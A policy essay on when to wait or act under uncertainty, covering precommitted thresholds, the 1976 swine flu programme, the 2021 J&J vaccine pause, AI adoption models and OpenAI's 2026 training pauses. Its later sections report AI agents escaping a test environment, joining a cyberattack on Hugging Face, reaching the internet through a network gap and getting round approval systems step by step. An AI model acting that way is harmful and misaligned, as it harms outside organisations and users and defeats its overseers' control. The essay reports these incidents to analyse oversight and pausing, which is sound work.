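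A company could make the difference visible by separating the decision to act on a threshold from the decision to change it. It would carry out the agreed action for the model that crossed the threshold and apply any new threshold only to later models, after an outside reviewer had examined the reasons for the change. The company would sometimes pay for safeguards that a harmless model did not need. If it cannot afford to do so, the agreed action is probably too expensive to attach to such an early signpost.

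### When companies wait for one another

Companies do not agree on which capabilities need a threshold. OpenAI has one for cyber capability. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned models and automated research. It has none for cyberattacks, although Anthropic has safeguards against them. A model could therefore reach the highest level of cyber danger under OpenAI's framework without crossing any cyber threshold under Anthropic's.

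It is also unclear what one company should do when another crosses a threshold. Suppose two companies would each value a joint pause at 10 points, pausing alone at 0, and carrying on at 6 whatever the other does. If q is the chance that the other company will pause, pausing is worth 10 × q on average, so a company should pause only if q is above 60%. Two companies that each put the chance at 50% will both carry on, although both would be better off pausing together. A public promise to pause helps only if the other company believes it, so outside inspection is valuable to the companies as well as to the public.

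Anthropic has tried to write such conditions down. If it has built or is about to build a model that crosses the threshold for automated research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same, it promises to delay as needed until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained. The promise lapses if Anthropic no longer thinks it has a significant lead, so it would not apply in a close race, where the pressure to cut corners is greatest. Anthropic also aims to follow its industry-wide recommendations where it can be confident that the other relevant developers are doing so. It concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

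### Emergency powers without a threshold

Governments could fill the gap, since they can compel every company at once. Recommendations put forward in California in November 2026 include emergency powers over AI, but do not define the thresholds at which officials could use those powers.

One reason to leave the trigger for emergency powers undefined is that the next emergency may be one that nobody listed. If the powers depended on a biology test, a government could not use them against a danger of another kind. WHO relies on judgement for the same reason, but its record with COVID-19 shows that declaring an emergency by judgement does not guarantee prompt action. Without a defined trigger, an official also has to establish that there is an emergency while the company concerned disputes it, possibly in court. Companies that do not know what would trigger the powers cannot prepare, and they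 may reasonably fear that officials will use the powers for political ends.

California could write down some thresholds without making the list exhaustive. For example, it could require officials to decide within 48 hours whether to act on a reported theft of the weights of a model with a company's highest danger rating, and to publish their reasons if they did not act. Officials could still act in situations outside the list, but only with the approval of a second body. Any emergency order would also need a rule for ending it, such as one that made it expire after 30 days unless officials renewed it based on new evidence.

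## Choosing reversible actions first

An emergency order that expires after 30 days is easier to justify than a permanent one, because officials can correct a mistake by letting the order lapse. Economists have calculated the value of keeping a decision open, and it can be large enough to justify postponing a project that would do more good than harm on average.

### What it is worth to wait and learn

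Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) considers whether to develop a wilderness when nobody yet knows how much people will come to value it. The land can still be developed later, but it cannot be restored once that happens. Henry's *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (1974) examines a similar choice about a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. Henry proved that planners who replace each uncertain quantity with its average make irreversible decisions too often, even if they are not averse to risk.

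Suppose a government is considering an irreversible programme with a 60% chance of gaining 100 and a 40% chance of losing 120. Starting now has an expected value of 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 120 = 12, so a planner who looks only at expected value would start now.

Waiting a year would cut the gain from 100 to 90. If the government learns during that year whether the programme works, it will go ahead only with a working programme, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 90 = 54. If it learns nothing and goes ahead anyway, waiting is worth 0.6 × 90 − 0.4 × 120 = 6. The difference of 48 is the expected loss that the information lets the government avoid (0.4 × 120). This is the quasi-option value, the value of new information to a government that has kept its decision open.

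Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied similar reasoning to business in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). A company that builds a factory usually cannot get its money back, but it can often delay until it knows more about prices and costs, as Pindyck had pointed out in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*. Their option value is the value of being able to wait minus the value of a now-or-never choice, which in the example is 54 − 12 = 42. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) examines how the two measures are related. Here they differ by 6, the average cost of the delay.

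The choice between starting and waiting comes down to a simple rule. If waiting will reveal the truth, wait when

chance of failure × loss > chance of success × cost of delay

In the example, the left side is 0.4 × 120 = 48 and the right side is 0.6 × 10 = 6. Waiting is better as long as the delay costs less than 80. The rule also gives the chance of success a government needs before it commits. If it had to decide now or never, a 55% chance would be enough. If it can wait a year at a cost of 10, it should start now only if the chance is above 92%.

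Waiting can be worthwhile even if the information is imperfect. Suppose the government commissions a study that is right 80% of the time, and goes ahead only if the result is favourable. Waiting is then worth 0.6 × 0.8 × 90 − 0.4 × 0.2 × 120, or about 34. Even a study that is right 60% of the time would make waiting slightly better than starting now.

According to the OECD, the argument for waiting depends on all three of uncertainty, irreversibility and the chance to learn. If the government could shut down a failed programme for a total loss of 10, starting now would have an expected value of 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 10 = 56, slightly more than waiting. Being able to undo a step is therefore a reason to take it early.

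Waiting also has little value if nobody learns anything in the meantime. Arrow and Fisher assumed that information would arrive with time whether or not anyone developed the land, which Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, called "independent learning". If the government can learn only by trying the programme, waiting is worth 6 and starting is worth 12. A trial at a tenth of full size would do much better. It gains 10 or loses 12, and if it succeeds, the other nine-tenths gain 81 a year later, so the plan is worth 0.6 × 91 − 0.4 × 12, or about 50. The chance to start small is one practical reason to consider more than all or nothing, and Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, warned that some of the standard conclusions change when a project can be of any size.

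### A procedure for ranking actions

Officials rarely have numbers this neat, but they can follow the same reasoning in four steps.

1. List the possible actions, including doing nothing and doing only part of the plan.
2. Price each action and its undoing. The price of doing nothing includes any opportunity that closes in the meantime.
3. Ask what each action would teach, and whether the answer would arrive before the next deadline.
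4. Take the cheapest action that buys enough protection or information.

The expected cost of an action is its initial cost plus the cost of undoing it multiplied by the probability of having to undo it. If that probability is 50%, an action that costs 10 and would cost 4 to undo has an expected cost of 12. One that costs 8 but would cost 20 to undo has an expected cost of 18, even though its initial cost is lower.

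Officials should decide how much risk reduction is enough before they compare prices, or they may end up with a token measure. Suppose a threat has a 30% chance of doing 100 units of damage. A step that costs 1 unit and lowers the chance to 29% prevents 1 unit of damage on average. A step that costs 10 units and lowers the chance to 10% prevents 20 units on average, a net gain of 10. The weaker step is easier to undo, but it isn't worth taking because it produces no net gain.

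### The swine flu programme of 1976

In early 1976, doctors found that recruits at Fort Dix, an army training camp in New Jersey, had caught a flu virus that normally infects pigs. One recruit died. *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), commissioned by the US health secretary, reconstructs the government's response. Experts believed that a related virus had caused the 1918 pandemic, which killed about 500,000 Americans, and that people under 50 had no specific immunity to it. Blood tests suggested that as many as 500 recruits had been infected, but by March investigators had found no spread between people anywhere else.

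CDC's vaccine advisers met on 10 March. Most privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2% and 20%, but they did not compare their numbers. They agreed that companies should make a vaccine. The decision was urgent because manufacturers grow flu vaccine in eggs and had about two weeks to arrange the supply.

One adviser, Russell Alexander of the University of Washington, wanted a pause between making the vaccine and using it. He asked at what point in the progress of the disease and the preparations they would stop preparing to immunise everyone and store the vaccine instead. A *New York Times* reporter who was present recalled that nobody answered.

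David Sencer, CDC's director, then combined manufacture and mass immunisation in a single "go or no go" proposal, which tied both to the egg deadline. On 24 March President Gerald Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole country. Applying the four steps shows how much the choices available that month differed.

| Action in March 1976 | Approximate cost | What officials could not undo |
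|---|---|---|
| Watch for more cases | Very little | Missing the egg deadline |
| Make vaccine and store it | $100 million | The spending |
| Make vaccine, store it and train people to give it quickly | $100 million plus training | The spending |
| Make vaccine and immunise everyone | $134 million | The spending and any side effects |

Watching was hard to reverse, though it looks like the most cautious choice, because without eggs there would have been no vaccine for the winter. The $100 million at-risk investment kept the other choices open. Immunisation was less urgent. The first injections could not begin before summer, so officials could have put off that decision for months without losing anything while they watched the southern hemisphere's flu season.

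The CDC had a serious objection to storing the vaccine. People need two weeks to develop immunity after an injection, and air travellers could carry the virus across the country in that time. CDC officials expected immunisation to take two to three months and a pandemic virus to become widespread in less than two months. If they were right, storing the vaccine would not have been enough.

In June Albert Sabin, who had developed a polio vaccine and at first backed Ford's programme, proposed shortening the lead time by having communities train volunteers in advance, so that they could immunise everyone in an area within a day or two. CDC called this infeasible, and state officials said their plans had gone too far to change. Most advisers sided with them. Neustadt and Fineberg found CDC's study of the question weak because it assumed, for example, that emergency clinics would close on Sundays.

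The early commitment sped up vaccination less than CDC had hoped. Insurers refused to cover the manufacturers, and the first injections were delayed until 1 October. More than 40 million people received the vaccine in the next eleven weeks. The pandemic never came, and on 16 December the government suspended the programme because of reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a paralysing illness that is occasionally fatal. The risk seemed to be 11 times higher among vaccinated people, at about 1 in 105,000, with a risk of death of 1 in 2 million. For 40 million people, that would mean about 380 cases and 20 deaths.

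Given the odds in March, the programme was less clearly a mistake than it looks in hindsight. At the same rate, immunising 200 million people would cause about 100 deaths. Storing the vaccine would avoid those deaths if no pandemic came, but the delay would cause extra deaths if one did. With a 20% chance of a pandemic, immunising as soon as possible would save lives on average if delay would cause more than 400 extra deaths in a pandemic. With a 2% chance, the threshold rises to 4,900, which the deaths from delay in a severe pandemic could well have exceeded.

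By October the virus had not spread in either hemisphere. If the chance of a pandemic had fallen to 0.1%, the delay would have had to cause about 100,000 deaths to justify immunising everyone. These figures leave out non-fatal paralysis and lost trust, which would both strengthen the case for storing the vaccine. The worst mistake was having no rule for how to use the evidence that would arrive over the summer.

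Neustadt and Fineberg thought the government should have made separate decisions about manufacturing the vaccine and giving it to people. It could have set a threshold for starting the injections, such as a second outbreak of a given size. They also recommended Alexander's question for general use: what evidence would make us change course, and to what? They preferred explicit probabilities but doubted that health officials would supply them. Ford had heard only that a pandemic was possible and that its probability was "unknown", so a summer without cases gave him no clear reason to reconsider.

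### A suspension that became permanent

The December suspension was supposed to give officials time to study the side effect. In January 1977 CDC's advisers recommended a limited restart, which would have cost only $15,000 to $30,000 for new consent forms. But with no swine flu in circulation, hardly anyone had a reason to restart. Few states would consider another public campaign, and mass immunisation never resumed.

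The suspension also held back a vaccine that people did need. Manufacturers had combined the swine flu vaccine with one against the Victoria strain, an ordinary flu that was dangerous to older people. When Victoria flu broke out in a Miami nursing home that January, the new health secretary could not release one vaccine without the other, so he decided to release the combined doses to people at high risk. If the doses had been separate, he could have released the Victoria vaccine alone.

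### The Johnson & Johnson pause of 2021

The CDC and the FDA faced a similar problem on 13 April 2021, when they recommended a pause in the use of Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine. Six women had developed blood clots in the brain and a low count of platelets, the cells that help blood to clot. One had died, according to AAFP's *ACIP Updates Recommendations on Johnson & Johnson Vaccine*. Nearly seven million people had received the vaccine by then, as reported in The Daily Northwestern's *Researchers find more favorable attitudes toward vaccination after J&J vaccine hold* (2021).

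Officials learned a good deal from the ten-day pause. MacNeil, Su and colleagues (2021) reported in *Updated Recommendations from the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices* that 15 clotting cases, three of them fatal, had been confirmed by 21 April, after 7.98 million doses. Thirteen of the patients were women aged 18 to 49, a rate of 7 per million doses in that group, compared with 0.9 for older women. There were no cases among men outside the vaccine's clinical trial. Doctors also learned not to treat these clots with heparin, a common anti-clotting drug.

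On 23 April CDC's advisers voted 10 to 4 to resume vaccinating all adults, with a warning about the clots. The four who voted against wanted a stronger warning for younger women. MacNeil and colleagues report CDC's estimate that resuming at half the earlier rate would prevent 586 to 1,435 COVID-19 deaths in six months, compared with 26 expected cases of clotting.

The vaccine's benefits outweighed its risks by much less for women under 50 than for older women. Among women of 50 and over, a million doses would prevent 394 deaths and cause one case of clotting. Among younger women, they would prevent six deaths and cause seven cases, of which one or two would be fatal if the death rate matched the one-fifth seen in the first 15 cases. The vaccine was still better than nothing for younger women, but most could choose an mRNA vaccine, which had no known link to the clots.

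Those other vaccines also limited the harm from the pause. At the earlier rate, about 1.1 million people would have received the Johnson & Johnson vaccine in ten days. Scaling down CDC's estimate suggests that if none of them had ever been vaccinated, between 65 and 160 more people would have died. The actual number was probably far lower, because people could take another vaccine or wait. A country with only one vaccine would have had a much harder choice, so a diverse portfolio makes it easier to stop and check a single project.

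Critics feared that the pause would put people off vaccination altogether. It did coincide with a collapse in demand for this vaccine. The share of adults willing to take it fell from 49% to 19% within a week, according to MacNeil and colleagues. Most researchers found little change in attitudes to COVID-19 vaccines in general:

- Salmon, Schuh and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of vaccine pause due to Thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome*, surveyed 56,193 unvaccinated adults. The share who were hesitant or opposed was rising by 0.7 percentage points a day before the pause and 0.4 during it, then levelled off.
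- Hsieh, Rak and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of the suspension of the J&J COVID-19 vaccine on vaccine hesitancy*, used census surveys and found no significant change in the trend. However, people who were already hesitant became more worried about safety and effectiveness.
- The COVID States Project's *Assessing the impact of the pause in Johnson & Johnson vaccine use* (2021) compared different people over time and also the same people before and after. The researchers thought major harm to attitudes very unlikely.

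This evidence has two weaknesses. The surveys measured what people said they would do, not how many were vaccinated. The whole country also paused at once, so there was no unaffected group for comparison, and hesitancy among the unvaccinated would have tended to rise anyway as the most willing people were vaccinated and left the group.

The averages also combine different reactions from people who trusted CDC and people who didn't. Salmon and colleagues told unvaccinated people about the pause and asked how it affected their willingness to take a different COVID-19 vaccine. Among those who distrusted CDC, 64% said they were less willing, compared with 22% of those who trusted it. Vague wording may have worsened the reaction. Mishra and Dexter showed 557 unvaccinated adults official web pages that mentioned "a small number of reports" of clots, and, according to the Alliance for Pandemic Preparedness,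 58% guessed that there had been 100 or more, when there were six at the time.

Officials could lift the pause in a day, but they had no equally quick way to restore demand. Some of the drop in demand was a sensible response to the clots and would have happened without a pause. The drop mattered most for people who were hard to reach twice, such as the homeless and housebound people to whom health departments had been giving this single-dose vaccine. When officials estimate how hard a pause will be to undo, they should include lost demand as well as the work of starting again.

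Even so, the 2021 pause was far easier to reverse than the 1976 suspension. The advisers held their first emergency meeting the next day and had a specific question to answer. The United States was also recording about 70,000 new COVID-19 cases a day, an obvious reason to resume.

### When the prospect of learning favours less protection

Money spent on protecting a wilderness or forest can be as hard to recover as the wilderness or forest itself, so the reasoning of Arrow, Fisher and Henry may favour putting off the protection. They are often read as making a case for caution because, in their examples, waiting protects the wilderness or the forest.

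Suppose there is a 30% chance that a threat is real, in which case it will do 200 units of damage to an unprotected country. Protection costs a nonrefundable 40. If the country waits a year and the threat is real, it will suffer 30 units of damage before the protection is in place. A country that expects to learn nothing should pay the 40 now, since waiting and then paying would cost 49 on average and never paying would cost 60. A country that will know the truth in a year should wait, because its expected cost is only 0.3 × (30 + 40) = 21.

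Charles Kolstad applied this point to climate policy in 1996. Greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for a long time, which favors cutting emissions sooner, but money spent on equipment to cut them cannot be recovered, which favors waiting. Alistair Ulph and David Ulph also found, in *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning* (1997), that the 1974 results do not automatically apply to global warming.

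Larry Epstein published a general test in 1980 that also covers choices of degree, such as how much to emit. Let V(x, π) be the best result people can achieve later if they choose x now and come to hold beliefs π. The test uses the change in V from a small increase in x. If this change is a convex function of π, the prospect of better information raises the best choice of x. If it is concave, the prospect lowers it. The reason is that better information spreads out the beliefs people may end up with, which raises the average of a convex function and lowers that of a concave one. If the function is neither convex nor concave, the test is inconclusive.

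Both numerical examples in this section are concave when x stands for committing now, so learning favours holding back in each. This holds even though one commitment is to a risky programme and the other is to a protection against risk.

Economists still disagree about how often the original conclusion holds. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* argues that the effect holds more widely than most researchers recognise, but fails when people are very unwilling to let their consumption vary over time. One possible reason is that better knowledge should make people better off later, so those who want a steady standard of living may use up more now.

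Planners therefore have to weigh the loss from committing too early against the damage from delay. In the threat example, the country should pay for protection now if a year's delay would do more than about 93 units of damage when the threat is real. An epidemic that doubles every week can pass such a point quickly, so it may be best to start protective measures first and learn more while they are in force.

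## Which AI policies keep options open

Writers on AI policy use the value of waiting to support opposite advice. Some economists want society to delay adopting AI until people know more about its dangers, because adoption may be irreversible. Others want governments to delay regulating AI until they understand the technology better, because a bad law can also be hard to reverse. The two sides disagree about which step is harder to undo and whether people discover AI's harms by waiting or by using it.

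### The case for adopting slowly

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, make the formal case for delaying adoption. In their model, each sector of the economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to be disastrous, in which case it does more harm than good in every sector that uses it. Switching back would then be better, but each sector has some chance of being unable to do so. For example, schools that have come to rely on language models may be unable to give them up even if the models clearly harm learning.

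Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming. If one is, it arrives at a constant rate, so each year without a disaster is mild evidence that the technology is safe. If the rate is 5% a year, someone who starts with a 20% probability that a disaster is coming should lower it to about 13% after ten years without one and 8% after twenty.

A sector should switch to the new technology when

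αN − O > μλη × [O / (ρ − g) + (δ − α)N / (ρ − G)]

- αN − O is the yearly gain from switching. O and N are the quality of the old and new technologies, and α is the new one's comparative advantage, or how well it suits the sector.
- μλη is the yearly chance of being stuck in a disaster. It multiplies the belief that a disaster is coming (μ), the rate at which it would arrive (λ) and the chance that the sector could not switch back (η).
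- O / (ρ − g) is the value of all the future output that a stuck sector would have had from the old technology. The discount rate ρ lowers the value of later output, and the old technology's growth rate g partly offsets this.
- (δ − α)N / (ρ − G) is the value of the net damage that a stuck sector would do from then on. Each unit of the new technology's quality does damage δ a year, and quality grows at rate G.

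Suppose the old technology has a quality of 1 and the new one 1.1, with a comparative advantage of 1 and damage of 2. The discount rate is 5% and the growth rates are 1% and 3%. The disaster rate is 5% a year, and the sector has a 50% chance of being stuck. Switching gains 0.1 a year. The loss from being stuck would be 1/0.04 + 1.1/0.02 = 80. Multiplying this by the disaster rate, the chance of being stuck and the belief in disaster, μ, gives an expected yearly loss of 80 × 0.05 × 0.5 × μ = 2μ. The sector should therefore switch only once μ is below 5%.

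From a starting belief of 20%, that takes about 31 years if the quality gap between the technologies stays fixed. If the gap widens by two percentage points a year, as the growth rates imply, the gain from switching rises, so the sector should switch after about 9 years, when the belief is still about 14%.

It can be better to wait longer when a technology improves faster. If the new technology grew by 4% a year instead of 3%, the wait would increase from 9 years to almost 12. According to Acemoglu and Lensman, this is because the damage from a disaster grows with the technology's abilities, and because a short delay gives up only a small share of benefits that will keep growing quickly for a long time.

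With the numbers they chose, Acemoglu and Lensman found that full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it grows by 3.8%. Private firms would adopt it sooner because they bear only part of the damage. In the example with a fixed gap, a firm that bore half the damage would switch once its belief fell below 16%, after about 5 years instead of 31. A tax on each sector equal to the expected damage that its firms ignore would correct this. If governments cannot set a separate tax for each sector, they can keep the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen.

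Nobody should take the 40 or 60 years literally, and Acemoglu and Lensman stress how uncertain their inputs are. In their model, a quiet decade also counts as evidence about the technology as a whole. But ten safe years with weak AI models may reveal little about much stronger ones, in which case we would learn less by waiting than the model assumes. The result also depends heavily on how easily the technology can be removed. If the chance of being stuck were 10% instead of 50%, the sector in the example could switch at any belief below 25%, so it could start immediately instead of waiting three decades.

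### When people learn by using the technology

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns at the same speed however many sectors adopt the technology. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) calls this "lab learning" and compares it with learning by doing, in which harms show up only when people use AI. In Gans's two-period model, using AI at 30% of full scale has a 30% chance of revealing a harm that exists, and using it at full scale is certain to reveal it.

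Suppose that full use brings a benefit of 10 in each period but does damage of 20 if AI is harmful, and that second-period results count for 90% as much as first-period ones. A planner who could learn nothing would adopt AI only if the chance of harm were below 50%. If use reveals the truth and can stop afterwards, the planner should adopt AI fully as long as

chance of harm < (1 + v)b / (d + vb)

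where b is the benefit, d the damage and v the weight on the second period. Here that is 19/29, or 66%. At a 60% chance of harm, the first period loses 2 on average, but there is a 40% chance that AI proves safe and yields 10 in the second. That chance is worth 0.4 × 0.9 × 10 = 3.6, so the trial is worth 1.6 overall.

If use cannot stop once it has begun, the planner should start smaller. At a 40% chance of harm, the best first step is about 78% of full scale. At 52%, someone who could learn nothing would stay out altogether, but the chance to learn justifies starting at about 46%. (Gans's January 2024 draft misprints two of the formulas for these results. The figures here follow from its underlying equations.)

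Gans's conclusions fit in a small table, where an optimist is someone who already expects AI to do more good than harm on average.

| Effect of learning on early adoption | Use can stop later | Use cannot stop later |
|---|---|---|
| People learn by using AI | Adopt more | Optimists adopt less, pessimists may adopt more |
| People learn in the laboratory | No change | Optimists adopt less, pessimists do not change |

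Delaying adoption therefore makes sense mainly when adoption is hard to reverse and people can learn without adopting. Acemoglu and Lensman chose their learning assumption partly for simplicity, and they leave small-scale experiments for later work.

Different harms probably belong in different rows. Gans suggests that laboratory tests work best when the thing under study behaves the same way outside the laboratory, as a medicine usually does. They work less well when people adapt. An early study of AI in schools might find that students lose motivation because assessment has become harder, but it might miss the personal tutoring that develops later. Before a model is released, researchers can test whether it gives dangerous advice about weapons, but they can't learn much about its effects on a whole school system that way.

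Tests can also miss problems in AI models themselves. In July 2026 OpenAI described a new model for long-running work that got around approval systems through a series of steps that each looked acceptable. The company found such problems while its own staff were using the model. It paused that use, then built new tests from the incidents. OpenAI could learn by doing with little harm because few people had access and it could withdraw the model. Nobody should choose to learn from a first incident that kills many people, even though it would also be informative.

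Being able to stop also depends on having an alternative. Gans points to nuclear power, where military needs shaped the early choice of reactor designs and later made it hard to switch to safer ones. If nearly all AI research goes into one design, society may discover a harm in time to act but have no good replacement. Gans therefore favours public funding for designs the market neglects, which is another reason to fund a diverse portfolio.

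### The case for regulating later

The same reasoning can support delaying laws that would restrict companies. In *The Value of Waiting*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, Rinehart (2025) compares the power to regulate to a company's option to invest later. Rinehart argues that a government can write a better law if it waits to see where problems arise.

Rinehart adds that existing rules still apply to AI while policymakers wait. The US federal government already has more than 500 regulations, standards and other documents that bear on AI, and officials can also use consumer protection law, product recalls and the courts. Rinehart concedes that waiting leaves companies unsure what rules they will face. That uncertainty helps explain why some large technology firms ask for federal legislation.

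The strength of this argument depends on how much harm each mistake would do, including harm that can't be undone. Suppose a needless law does 2 units of harm a year and takes five years to repeal, for a total of 10. If lacking a needed law would also do 10 units of harm, the rule for false alarms puts the cutoff at 10 / (10 + 10), so legislators should act if they think the law is more than 50% likely to be needed. If some of the harm from lacking the law were permanent, and the total were 40, the cutoff would fall to 10 / (10 + 40) = 20%.

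Legislators can lower the cutoff further by making the law easier to undo. If it expired after two years unless they renewed it, a needless law would cause a loss of only 4, and the cutoff would be 4 / (4 + 40), or about 9%. But a needed law could also lapse while legislators were busy or divided.

The existing powers that Rinehart lists work best for harms that officials can stop or compensate for afterwards. A recall does little once thousands of people have copied a model. Rinehart responds that, for the gravest risks, detection matters more than prevention. But a government can't detect much inside AI companies unless it employs people who understand the technology and requires companies to report what they find. Rinehart's argument therefore seems to support some early regulation.

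### Building capacity before restricting AI

In their April 2026 essay *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, propose early regulation of roughly this kind. They want governments to avoid heavy restrictions for now, but to quickly build the ability to impose good ones if much more powerful AI arrives. They doubt that legislators can write detailed rules from forecasts, and cite solar power, whose growth forecasters underestimated for more than a decade.

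Under the proposals Bullock (2026) summarises, governments would protect whistleblowers, require companies to report on risks, and set up secure ways to share the information. They would also change their hiring rules to attract AI experts, encourage companies to improve security, and support independent testing. Bullock cites Britain's AI Security Institute as a success and says it receives ten times the funding of its American counterpart.

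Most of these are low-regret actions, meaning their regret is small in every future considered. If AI progress stalls, a government will have spent some money on salaries and some time reading reports of little use. If progress continues, it will have a head start on training staff and learning to interpret companies' reports, which can take years. Winter and Bullock argue that a government that waits for unmistakable evidence before building capacity will probably be too late to respond in proportion.

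Some safeguards have to be built before they are needed. Gans suggests a digital library of historical records with timestamps that nobody can alter. If convincing AI forgeries of old documents later became common, people could check a document against the library. A library created after the forgeries had spread would be much less useful.

People who are confident that AI is extremely dangerous object that radical optionality does too little, because a well-staffed agency that only collects reports does not stop a company from training a dangerous model. Bullock accepts that they could reasonably want restrictions now, but replies that his approach would still be better than the status quo. Libertarians object that a government given new powers will find unnecessary uses for them. Bullock admits that officials might abuse these powers, but expects companies to prefer a competent regulator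 to a hurried one if the public suddenly demands action.

A reader who commented on Bullock's article raised a more practical problem. On 29 June 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that the president can fire members of the Federal Trade Commission, which handles many technology cases, at will. The commenter doubted that an agency under such political control could build the expert staff the plan needs. Another reader pointed out that governments still have to decide when to use the powers they have built. Thresholds are one way to do this, and without them "restrict later if necessary" can end up meaning never restricting.

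### How far each step can be undone

"Adopt slowly" and "regulate slowly" can each involve several measures, some much easier to reverse than others. The table lists measures that companies and governments are considering, from easiest to hardest to undo.

| Step | How to undo it | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing training | The developer restarts it | Lost time and the cost of idle equipment |
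| Requiring reports | Legislators or regulators drop the requirement | Past paperwork, and any secrets that leaked |
| Offering a model through a company's servers | The company switches off access | Harm already done, and users who depend on the model |
| Restricting AI by statute | Legislators repeal the law or let it expire | Products that nobody built and companies that left |
| Publishing a model's weights | Nobody can recall the copies | Every copy, including those without safeguards |

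Details can change which policies are easier to undo. A statute that expires after a year may be easier to undo than the release of a hosted model that hospitals and schools have come to depend on. A company can switch off its servers in minutes, but the decision becomes harder as more people build their work around the model. Switching off the servers also withdraws the model only if nobody has stolen the weights, so the reversibility of a hosted release depends partly on good security.

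A company can host a model first and publish the weights later, but it can't withdraw the weights once they are published. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of enabling misuse that would do 100 units of harm, and hosting it for a year before publication would deprive users of 2 units of benefit. By the rule for waiting, the company should host it first, because the expected harm avoided (0.05 × 100 = 5) is more than the expected benefit lost (0.95 × 2 = 1.9). This assumes a year of hosting would reveal the danger. It might not, since some misuse becomes possible only when people can retrain the model themselves.

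Publishing a model's weights preserves the option to keep using and studying it, even if its developer raises prices, withdraws it or goes bankrupt. Nobody can take the copies back, which protects users and independent researchers but also prevents the developer from stopping misuse by withdrawing the model. The case for publication is therefore good for clearly harmless models and gets weaker as the worst plausible misuse becomes more serious.

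### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI's experience in 2026 shows how the first step in the table works in practice. In July, thousands of its AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, escaped the closed environment where the company was testing them. Hundreds took part in a cyberattack on Hugging Face, another AI company, according to *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026). OpenAI discovered the attack on 20 July and moved to shut the agents down.

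OpenAI announced its first pause on 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). For two weeks it had stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models practise tasks and receive rewards, on the latest models it meant to release. It attributed the pause to the attack and to early evidence that its coming model Astra might reach the "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. Kahn dates the pause to late July, but OpenAI did not determine until 7 August that Astra might have crossed the threshold. The attack therefore seems to have been the bigger reason for the pause.

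Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that OpenAI had paused development for safety reasons for the first time. Staff checked each type of training or testing separately and let it resume once it met stricter rules on isolation and monitoring. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 18 August, while smaller runs provided evidence about the models' behaviour and the new safeguards.

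OpenAI reported "great cost and delays" but gave no total. Experts interviewed by *Fortune* estimated that the computing needed to investigate the attack cost $4 million to $15 million, not counting the delay to research. The new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing used to run the monitored models. On a fixed budget, that leaves 100/120, or 83%, for the work itself, which is equivalent to losing two months a year. The lasting safeguards may well set that work back more than the pause did.

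How quickly an AI developer can pause an activity depends on its shutdown mechanism. Under the rules announced in August, OpenAI staff were expected to pause an activity if they could not show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert was false. On 20 September, an agent that was supposed to search only a stored copy of the web found a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. According to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026), monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown did not work and the run continued for about another two and a half hours.

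OpenAI stopped the run and then paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's two conditions for restarting: it had to confirm that it had closed the gap and carry out further attacks on its own defences. Training resumed on 1 October, eleven days after the escape.

The second pause produced useful information. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their closed environments. The agents found flaws that nobody at the company had known about, and OpenAI fixed them before it resumed training. They also found a serious flaw in Brotli, a program that much of the internet uses to compress data. A pause of the same length without this testing would not have revealed these flaws.

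Restarting was easy both times, unlike after the swine flu suspension of 1976, because OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to resume training. An AI company's more likely mistake is therefore to restart too early, and the escape in September suggests that OpenAI had done so in August. OpenAI's second set of conditions was more specific, but the company still decided for itself whether it had met them. In October, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, disclosed several weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. According to Reuters, OpenAI said it had patched the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the fixes.

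A pause also can't undo the harm that led to it. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and some incidents had exposed ChatGPT users' private images. Continuing to train was the less reversible choice in July, although it would have looked like carrying on as normal.

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, talked to staff about a voluntary pause with other AI companies, but Siddiqui (2026) noted in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that agreement might be difficult. Later that month, President Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes". OpenAI still expects to "hit pause" again as new problems emerge, according to Condon (2026) in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*.

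Both pauses began after agents had escaped. On 28 September, during the second pause, OpenAI proposed an earlier check. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* recommends requiring developers to produce structured evidence of safety before they continue any reinforcement learning run on their most advanced models.

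## Scaling up only after milestones are met

OpenAI wants developers to produce safety evidence before they continue a training run. This would work as a milestone gate, which lets a project grow only after it has shown specified evidence. When evidence is missing, a gate keeps the project at its present size, whereas a threshold lets it carry on until a signal appears and somebody has to add protection.

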